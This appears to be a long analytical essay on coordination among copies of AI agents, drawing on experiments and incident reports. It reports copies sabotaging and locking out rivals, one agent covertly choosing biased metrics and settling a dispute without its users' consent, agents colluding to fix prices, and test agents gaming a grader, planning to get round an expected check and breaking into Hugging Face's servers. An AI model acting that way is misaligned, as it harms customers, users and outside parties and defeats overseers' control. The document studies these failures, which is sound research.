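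People who deploy AI agents give them work more often than games, and the orders may clash without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on this, inspired by something the company had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each received an order to rewrite the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The experimenters ran 120 episodes with each model and watched the copies for up to four hours per episode.

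Copies of every model soon assumed the other copies were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Some disguised what they were doing or shut their rivals out of the shared machine. Copies of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly ended the conflict by such force or did not end it. In other episodes, all but one copy gave up. Copies of Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, reached a truce in 98% of their episodes.

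The copies had the same parameters, so the conflict must have come from their instructions and from what happened afterwards. Each copy adopted its user's task as its own goal and gave little weight to its resemblance to the others. A developer who wants copies to cooperate therefore has to consider both how to train them and what users will ask of them.

Some of the damage came from misunderstanding rather than from the conflict itself. Each copy saw its work disappear and assumed the others were hostile, when they were only following orders like its own. Copies should be unusually good at avoiding this mistake, because a copy can ask itself what orders would make it behave as the others do. The older models rarely seem to have done this. Anthropic thinks that successful coordination depends partly on whether a model considers the others' goals and foresees their reactions. Copies that made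 peace often left apologies in shared files, removed their sabotage, explained their conflicting orders and asked a human to decide.

In some episodes, even copies of the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can use force sooner. Copies of a superintelligence might find a compromise before any fighting began, but if they didn't, they could do much more damage in the first few minutes than these models could.

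In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter with a contest over which language gave the fastest application. The copy assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two copies accepted the result, although they could presumably have gone back to sabotage.

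This was a good outcome for the group, because it ended a wasteful fight with little effort. But two of the three users had not agreed to the contest and did not get what they had asked for. If the copies had waited for a human to choose a language, they would have cooperated just as well with each other and served their users better. Anthropic tested only its own models and did not report any groups that mixed different models, so the experiment can't show whether copies settle conflicts more easily than different models do.

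### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

Users rarely have such completely opposed aims. They usually compete for something scarce, and a compromise would suit most of them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies 77 such cases in four simulated settings. It compares a team of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that serves all the users. The coordinator resembles the imaginary decision-maker in the definition of perfect cooperation because it has everyone's information, but it can still make mistakes.

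In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each want a correction included in a software release, but there isn't time to test every correction. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which can see them only by rescheduling someone's routine appointment. In the fourth, a group orders food or makes a shared booking, and one person has a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

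The table gives results for teams that could exchange messages. For the first two settings, the figures are percentages of the greatest possible value. For the clinic, they are percentages of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient with no appointment.

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
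| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 71 | 83 | 85 | 89 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 70 | 85 | 45 | 60 |

In the food and booking cases, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba also did worse in teams. Paliskara and colleagues did not test teams that mixed different models, so the worse results come from dividing the work among agents, whether or not they are copies.

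The causes differed between settings. In the computing case, many agents never did anything. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%, and the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 82% to 25%. This looks like the reduced effort in Latané's shouting experiments, but effort has no obvious downside for these agents. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs mattered most.

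Conflict was easier to see among the OpenAI and Alibaba models. Their agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same case, probably because an agent was at least setting priorities. So a group can produce more in total while treating some of its users worse. The Opus 5 teams spread the benefits more evenly.

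In the clinic, most failures had little to do with rival interests. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts came in over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often booked a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of patients without direct messages and 70% with them, across the episodes that both kinds of team ran. The teams without messages could still learn from other agents through shared notes about the patients.

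The group orders failed mainly because of timing. The special request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the cases that agent hadn't read it yet. A shared goal would not have removed this delay. When the experimenters blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the episodes that had previously failed, compared with 46% when those episodes were repeated without the block.

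Other remedies were just as simple. Adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank the work by value helped teams with 4 or 8 members beat the coordinator on the computing budget. In the clinic, clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions. Human organisations use managers and standing procedures for the same purposes.

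The users had different aims throughout, yet much of the loss came from missing priorities, unread messages and hesitation. Better agents could avoid all three without caring any more about each other's users, but someone would still have to decide whose job to drop. Paliskara and colleagues measured success by a value they assigned to each job, and a researcher whose job ranked last might not accept those values.

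### Making the same selfish choice

Copies tend to behave alike, which can hurt them when each is trying to get ahead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

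An agent that asked more often than the others would have moved ahead of them. When all the agents asked more often, none gained and the system had little capacity left for work. People do the same when they all rush for one exit, but they differ in how quickly they think of a tactic and how far they will take it. Copies may all think of the same tactic at once and take it equally far.

Something similar happened when Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures, but the standard payoffs illustrate the loss. Over ten rounds, two copies get 30 points each if they always cooperate, but 20 each if both switch to defection after the fifth round. Neither gets the 5 points for defecting alone, because both switch in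 the same round.

Superrational reasoning is supposed to prevent joint defection, since each copy should foresee that the other will defect if it does. The copies made matching choices, as the argument predicts, but evidently didn't take this into account when choosing. Similarity alone therefore isn't enough for cooperation, and copies also have to reason about it. A superintelligence would surely notice the correlation. Whether it would then cooperate depends on its decision theory, because a causal reasoner could foresee the joint defection and still see no reason to change its choice.

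Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might help the agents in the queue agree on rules, though the result would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. It expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and often different developers.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Copies sometimes cooperate very well when people would prefer them to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. It told each one to maximise its own profit, so their goals conflicted.

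Suppose three sellers pay 10 for an item, charge 16 and share 90 customers equally. Each earns 30 × 6 = 180. If one cuts its price to 15 and all the customers switch to it, it earns 90 × 5 = 450. But the others can match the cut in the next round, and then each earns 150. In a single round, each seller has a reason to undercut the rest until the price is close to 10. Over many rounds, the sellers can all earn more by holding the price at 16 than by undercutting each other, and the 90 customers together pay 540 more per round than they would at cost.

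When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct messaging, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A rule against private messages would not have been enough to protect customers.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the collusion came from the agents being copies, because human sellers also learn to avoid price wars and there was no comparison group of people or of different models. Similarity probably makes collusion easier, since a seller that knows how its rivals think can expect them to understand an unspoken offer to keep prices high. The agents also had good reason to collude, because their instructions were to maximise profit and apparently didn't require them to compete fairly.

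Agents that share a goal can also collude. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog compared single agents with teams of agents working toward a common goal, in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical. Better cooperation within a group can therefore make things worse for people outside it, whether the members started with the same aims or negotiated an agreement.

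Customers might be safer if competing sellers used models from different developers. Affonso's results suggest that these models differ widely in how readily they cooperate. But Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different developers can make very similar strategic decisions, so a market could become less competitive even if every seller used a different model.

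## Experiments in which copies of a model share a task

When copies had opposing instructions or separate scores, it was often hard to tell whether they failed because their goals conflicted or because they organised their work badly. In other experiments, every copy had the same task. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although a copy might still put getting its own work accepted ahead of the result. Most failures in such a group should therefore come from incompatible plans, information split between copies, or mistakes that the copies share.

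### Searching for software flaws

An agent can usually find a security flaw in one file without knowing what other agents have found elsewhere, so the search is easy to divide. The simplest method is to assign each agent its own section of the code and let it work alone. Anthropic compared this method with a swarm of 45 agents that all ran on the same model. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the same instructions to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could talk on a shared forum and had to review each other's findings. A separate agent then decided which reported flaws were real and new. The table gives the results for the model Mythos Preview.

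| | Independent agents | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens per flaw | about 310,000 | about 100,000 |

On these figures, the swarm found flaws at a third of the independent agents' cost. But the independent agents were told to search only each project's core directories, while the swarm could search wherever flaws were easiest to find. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories.

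That leaves roughly 133 flaws inside them. If we divide all of the swarm's tokens among these, each flaw took about 200,000 tokens to find. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis. The independent agents' figure of 310,000 tokens per flaw is based on only 21 flaws, and if they had found five more by luck, it would have been 250,000.

The swarm's advantage therefore seems to have come largely from choosing where to look. Independent agents with the same freedom might also have done better, though without a forum many would probably have searched the same easy places. The experiment introduced the freedom and the forum together, so it can't show how much the swarm gained from talking.

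Only 12 flaws appeared in both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. That seems generous to the independent agents, because the swarm also found more than half of the flaws they found, and they added only nine to its 266.

The overlap can also be used to estimate roughly how many flaws both searches missed. The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents had found, or 57%. If the 133 flaws it found in the core directories are the same share of all the flaws there, those directories contain about 230 flaws, and both searches missed about 90 of them. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the two searches were independent, and copies of one model are likely to notice and overlook the same flaws.

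The agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, although they all started with identical instructions. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

### Building one program together

An agent that missed something in the flaw search did not spoil anyone else's work, but a mistake in a large software project can, because the project's parts depend on one another and keep changing. Anthropic tested how swarms handle such a project by asking them to build an open-world fantasy game, played as text in a web browser. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository for the project's files. Anthropic tried five Claude models and swarms of 10 to 80 agents.

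An agent that finished a piece of work submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version of the game. Two requests conflict if they change the same lines in different ways. A request can also become outdated if other agents' work changes the files while it waits. The number of pairs of agents that might conflict grows much faster than the group. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and eighty form 3,160.

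The share of requests that the agents merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, about one per agent per hour, and both merged few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The three newer models merged most of theirs.

Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, did so with agents that hardly worked together and mostly kept to their own files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the average proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much the agent itself wrote in each file. An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another would score 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, because others wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second. An agent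 that wrote 10 lines in each of ten 100-line files would score 90%. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of sharing.

Copies that keep to their own files may be dividing the work sensibly, as human programmers do when they split a large system into modules so that they don't have to consult each other about every change. But agents that never touch each other's files may also build parts that don't fit together, and we can't tell from the score whether they divided the work well or simply lacked contact. The finished games are better evidence, and they were all bad. They did not run at human speed, had baffling interfaces, and would have taken players a long time to learn.

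Anthropic also tried three ways of organising the swarms. One set of instructions told the agents to form teams, another named the teams they should form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, and the last made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference, because the agents mainly lacked good judgment about what makes a game enjoyable, and a copy promoted to chief executive has no better judgment than the copies it directs. Patel's imagined company, where copies of one person run everything, would have the same weakness in any field where that person's judgment was poor. In Paliskara's experiment on computing budgets, an extra agent that ranked the jobs helped small teams a great deal because what they mainly lacked was an agent to set priorities.

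How a swarm is organised can matter more when success is easy to check. Cursor, which makes programming software, asked an old and a redesigned version of its agent swarm to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. It gave both versions the same models and the same amount of time, and scored them on tests it had withheld from them. The new version did better with every combination of models. With xAI's Grok 4.5, the new version passed 80% of the tests within four hours, while the old one got so far out of control that Cursor had to pause it before its second hour.

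This is a company's account of its own product, so it needs independent confirmation. But since the models were the same, the difference must have come from how the agents worked together. In some runs, a highly capable model planned the work and a cheaper one carried it out, and the results were about as good as when one model did everything. If that is generally true, a swarm may not need every member to be a copy of the best model.

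It is less clear who will design the organisation. *The Dot and the Swarm*, from One Useful Thing, retracts its writer's earlier expectation that people would build teams of agents as carefully as they build companies. The writer, who teaches managers, now thinks organising work is one more thing AI systems can learn. Anthropic's results fit this view fairly well, because newer models merged far more of their work without better instructions.

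Learning to organise may take special training, however. In interviews reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, explained how the company taught its models to work in groups. Its earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone. Messages from other agents distracted them, and they seemed to prefer working by themselves. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve things together, which Brown called very difficult. Being copies of a capable model evidently did not make the agents good teammates. A superintelligence might need much less practice, but teamwork would still be a skill separate from having the same parameters and the same goal.

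### Facts spread among four copies

Anthropic ran a test that came close to measuring directly how far a group falls short of perfect cooperation. It was modelled on the human experiments about facts that only one member knows. Groups of four agents chose between two options in situations such as hiring someone, making an investment or buying a property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the facts showing that the other was better were spread among them. The agents discussed the choice, and then each voted. The experimenters ran 400 episodes with each model, and also had a single agent decide alone with all the facts.

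| Who decided | Share of episodes in which the better option won |
|---|---|
| Four copies of Mythos 5 | about 85% |
| Four copies of another Claude model | 17% to 36%, depending on the model |
| One agent with all the facts | near 100% |

If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would pick the better option in 31% of episodes. Most of the models therefore did about as well as chance, or worse, after a full discussion. They could reason well about the facts, as the single agents showed, but they failed to bring the facts together.

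The agents' aims are unlikely to explain this, since nothing in the test gave an agent a reason to prefer the worse option. The agents could also have begun by writing out everything they knew, which would have put the group in the single agent's position. Anthropic points out that, for the group to succeed, an agent has to realise that information only it has could decide the matter, and the others have to take that information seriously when they already seem to agree.

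Copies have a particular reason to distrust this kind of agreement, because those that have read the same facts would probably reach the same opinion separately. If three copies agree and a fourth knows something new, the fourth should give that fact far more weight than being outnumbered three to one would suggest. Copies could work this out more easily than people, who rarely know how similarly their colleagues think.

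Mythos 5's result suggests that better models will come closer to perfect cooperation on small problems like these. With 400 episodes, chance can't explain its lead of about 50 percentage points over the next best model. A superintelligence might cooperate perfectly when all the facts fit on a page. This test doesn't cover the harder case, in which each copy knows far more than the others can read.

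Sharing facts is also risky, because some reports may be false. Anthropic studied this with a single agent that relied on four scouts for information about a world it could not see, such as how fast traffic was moving on different routes. The scouts were simple scripts, not AI agents. Their reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions per episode, and nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. It could have worked this out because the lying scout's reports sometimes contradicted those of two honest scouts.

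Newer models generally caught the liar more often. When the lies became frequent, Mythos 5's route choices were still about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Even when copies share a goal, one could be mistaken, or an outsider could give it false information or change its instructions. Copies that trusted it completely would then spread the error. Making them more suspicious in general is a poor solution, because an agent that discounts unusual reports will resist a lying scout but also ignore the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on circumstances, and that people manage this with help from institutions such as courts, peer review and reputation. All the models it tested understood in the abstract that a consensus is not necessarily evidence, but they did not act on this unless prompted to.

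### Thirty agents and one branch name

Conformity is the tendency of similar agents to make the same choice, or to follow the majority, even when the choice is wrong. It can appear before the agents communicate. In an early version of the game project, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time. Each first created a branch for its own changes, and 18 of them named theirs "mvp-game-loop".

A repository can hold only one branch with a given name, so most of these agents would have had to choose another name or risk mixing up their work. That is a minor problem, but the same habit would waste a lot of work if the agents were choosing tasks. If there were 30 tasks, and 18 agents picked the same one while the other 12 each picked a different one, they would cover 13 tasks, or 43%, instead of the 64% they could expect from choosing at random.

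The branch names might have differed more if the agents had started one after another, since later ones could have seen which names were taken. But being able to communicate doesn't always help. When Anthropic asked another swarm to have each agent create something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws a scene by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have told each other about them. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

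Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. Two copies that lost contact and had to pick a meeting place would probably do better than two strangers. Similarity hurts when a group depends on its members being different, such as when several of them check the same work. Suppose five reviewers each judge a piece of code correctly 80% of the time, and the group follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and four of the reviews add nothing. If they think alike in half of the cases and independently in the other half, the majority is right 87% of the time.

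Giving the copies different information and instructions would reduce this problem, but making the model more capable might not. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes, and its copies might know to vary their approaches, but they would have no way to look for errors that none of them could recognise.

### Following the majority

Agents can also become more alike by watching each other. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*. The researchers formed groups of agents from 10 models in the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. They then showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing,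 and no instructions to follow the majority.

Most models tended to switch to the more popular option, and small early leads could grow until the whole group agreed. All the models followed the same mathematical law, with one number that varied between them. De Marzo and colleagues call it the majority force because it measures how strongly the most popular choice attracts an agent. Physicists use the same law to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

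In the standard physical model, a unit picks option A with probability ½(1 + tanh(βm)). Here m is the share that has chosen A minus the share that has chosen B, β is the strength of the attraction, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A lead tends to grow only if β is above 1. Suppose 60% have chosen A, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, the next unit picks A with probability 77%, which is more than 60%, so the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the lead tends to shrink and the group stays divided.

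When the attraction is weak, a small group can still reach agreement by luck, but the chance falls exponentially as the group grows. If agents choose by tossing coins, four of them will all agree one time in eight, and thirty about once in 500 million. De Marzo and colleagues used their law to estimate the largest group in which each model could reach a consensus.

| Model | Largest group that reaches consensus |
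|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | around 30 |
| GPT-4o | roughly 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | around 1,000, possibly more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at least 1,000, the largest group tested |

More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups than less capable ones. The models tested are all old by now, so the study is weak evidence about the maximum group size for current models, and a superintelligence may have no practical limit.

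This ability falls short of cooperation, since the task had no right answer and each agent knew exactly what the others knew. According to Öz, De Marzo said that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. A strong attraction to the majority is what drivers need when choosing a side of the road, but in the hidden-profile test it would make the group choose the worse option, because the majority starts out wrong. De Marzo also warns that agents that each have good values could settle into harmful behaviour as a group, purely through conformity.

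The two experiments suggest that greater capability can have opposite effects. It helped copies of Mythos 5 use a fact that only one of them knew, but it also allowed larger groups of older models to agree on something for no reason. Nobody gave the same models both tests, so it is hard to predict from these results whether more intelligent copies would agree only when they should.

### How much a larger group gains

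If copies cooperated perfectly on a task that they could divide freely, a hundred of them would finish it a hundred times as fast as one. Developers have started to measure how far real groups of agents fall short of this. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that describes how the company tested the model) reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly made the work faster.

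Suppose a test has ten problems. In a single attempt, the model has a 90% chance of solving each of the first three and a 10% chance of solving each of the next three, and it never solves the last four. Assume the agents make independent attempts and recognise a correct answer when one of them finds it.

| Agents | Problems solved on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 |

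The first ten agents add two solved problems, the next ninety add one, and the next nine hundred add almost none. Real swarms can do more than repeat the same attempt, but this shows why more copies may help so little once a group has solved every problem the model can solve. Conformity would reduce the gains further, since ten copies that all try the same approach are effectively making one attempt.

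In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks adding agents helps to solve many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, where the gains "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". On his reading of the experiments with larger teams, each tenfold increase in agents brings at best the same additional gain as the one before, and often a smaller one. He acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and that the pattern may change.

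Some evidence favours teams over single agents. On 17 September 2026, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, published a comparison of single agents with several kinds of team. Understanding AI reports that teams scored higher on certain tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. A team finished one task on which the single agent failed completely. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

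A possible explanation is that a single agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, while a team can divide the text among its members. If so, a group of copies can sometimes do things that one copy could not do however long it worked. But the result comes from a few tasks, and it may not hold for a future AI that can work with much more text at once.

Researchers can also compare swarms with human teams using a number from economics. If N people work on a problem, economists often assume that they progress N^λ times as fast as one person. The exponent λ measures how well the work can be divided. If it is 1, no effort is lost, and if it is 0, extra people don't help. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it is lower when people duplicate or obstruct each other's work.

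Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Understanding AI, he considers this very close to economists' estimates for human teams. The table shows what these values would mean if they held for groups of every size. The labour columns compare the agents' total hours with the hours one agent would need.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Labour if λ = 0.5 | Labour if λ = 0.7 |
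|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 10 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 100 times | 16 times |

For example, a job that takes one agent 100 hours would take 100 agents between 4 and 10 hours. They would work 400 to 1,000 hours in total, so at least three-quarters of their labour would serve only to finish the job sooner. To halve the remaining time, the developer would need between 2.7 and 4 times as many agents. The figures for the largest groups in the table are extrapolated. OpenAI, for instance, has not repeated its 10,000-agent mathematics run with a smaller group, because such runs are so expensive.

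Small differences in the exponent matter for predictions about AI systems that improve AI. Naam cites a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. He also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

| Assumption | Effect of twice as much labour | Effect of ten doublings (1,024 times as much) |
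|---|---|---|
| Ord's lower estimate | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| Ord's upper estimate | 1.6 times | 128 times |
| Davidson and Eth | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6 times | about 14,000 times |

The rows do not measure quite the same thing. Ord counts agents, and "effective" labour may already exclude duplicated effort, in which case the comparison exaggerates the disagreement. The comparison still shows how much a forecast can depend on whether a million copies would work like a million independent researchers.

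Ord's comparison raises a problem for the claim that copies would cooperate far better than people. Human teams lose effort to rivalry, shirking and bargaining, and agents that share a task should lose much less. If the agents' exponent is no higher than that of humans, human researchers may lose little effort to these conflicts, or agents may lose about as much to duplicated work, abandoned pull requests and other failures as humans lose to conflict. The exponent may also mostly reflect the tasks, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however cooperative or intelligent the workers are.

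The estimate is too uncertain to show which of these explanations is right. At 100 agents, the two ends of Ord's range already differ by a factor of 2.5, and estimates for human researchers come from different kinds of work. A swarm might also improve considerably with practice. Understanding AI says the exponent may rise as companies get better at training agents to work together, and notes that AI research resembles the long, checkable tasks on which the Microsoft and Berkeley teams did best. Brown does not expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster soon, but he does not rule out a threefold speedup.

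An essay published by Epoch AI gives a reason why the exponent may not stay fixed. It proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Systems for running teams of agents are one example. If a company can run 10,000 copies but its methods for merging their work can handle only 500, the other 9,500 add nothing until those methods improve. The copies might develop better methods themselves, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at this, but each improvement would help only until the group outgrew it.

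## What large groups of AI agents have done in practice

In most of the experiments on shared tasks, the researchers chose the problem, the rules and the number of agents. In the summer of 2026, three groups of agents arranged at least part of their work themselves. Nearly all the agents in each group were copies of one model. One group attacked another company, one split over cheating, and one produced a mathematical proof.

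### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents had worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

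OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. By accident, perhaps 30% to 40% of these tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared storage system. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to make the grader pass them, and a method that one agent found would work for the rest. So although each agent had its own task and score, their interests mostly coincided.

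Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the board soon met another with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and gave it its notes. The second agent became the most active organiser. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and assigned jobs to particular agents, which often divided them further. It sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had at some point received work that originated with it. The other 90% of assignments came from other agents, so the group had several organisers. Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face and sent others to work in separate "lanes".

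The agents shared what they knew far more readily than the groups of four in Anthropic's test of scattered facts. They posted about 37,000 messages to share information or ideas, 19,000 to ask questions or make requests, and only 3,800 to coordinate work. The message board probably made sharing easier, because an agent could post a discovery without having to persuade a group that already seemed to agree.

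The agents also invented rules to avoid getting in each other's way. An agent could own a shared file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another found that somebody had overwritten its work after it had asked them to hold off.

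New habits spread slowly, even among copies. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for itself and announced it, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. A few minutes after that, it tried to answer a colleague by the new method, but the colleague had no mailbox yet. Copies may be especially likely to think of the same convention separately, but they can't benefit from it until the others know about it.

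The agents also had trouble telling each other apart. One posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then published keys for digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures let readers check that two messages came from the same sender, but not whether the sender deserved trust. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

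The group's worst mistake was a shared belief that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the right answer to every task, but they had concluded from the paper describing the test that there would be such a check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used none, so the agents spent days trying to get round a safeguard that did not exist. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how it worked. The agents had difficulty testing their belief because each one shut down after submitting its answer and could not easily tell the others whether it had passed.

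### Why the agents helped one another

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most of the 100 gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain infrastructure or passwords for the group | 66 |
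| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or it fell to them in the division of labour | 25 |
| To restart the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, nearly every agent had a reason connected with its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But self-interest alone doesn't explain the agents' behaviour, because a general method for passing the test was a public good, and purely selfish agents would have left the search to others. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to free-ride. Many posted discoveries that could not help their own task, and some wrote in their reasoning that they did so to help their peers.

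The agents seem to have cooperated because they were in the same situation, which can also be true of different models. They did not seem to use "peers" to mean copies of the same model. None of the reasons in the table concerns shared parameters, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the research model. Agents did form teams with what they called "exact duplicates", but these were agents with the same task. Two groups of copies with opposed tasks might have treated each other quite differently, as Anthropic's three programmers with incompatible orders did at first.

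### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment that would end its run has a 10% chance of giving 200 other agents a method that works. Running the experiment would lose the agent 0.05 expected passes and gain the others 20, which is worthwhile if it cares equally about every agent's success but not if it cares only about its own. An agent with no chance of passing loses nothing by running the experiment, so its choice to do so is little evidence of what it wants.

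Many volunteers were close to that last position. Organisers assigned recruiters to look for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets. Others volunteered because they thought the grader would disqualify them anyway. In one early experiment, an agent agreed to try something that might crash its run and promised to report the result, but it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others had decided that the agent was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

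Other agents needed persuading. One promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent told it that its score was already lost, that the result would help hundreds, and that it should "please honor commit". The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the others and appears to have decided to take part. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, also hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

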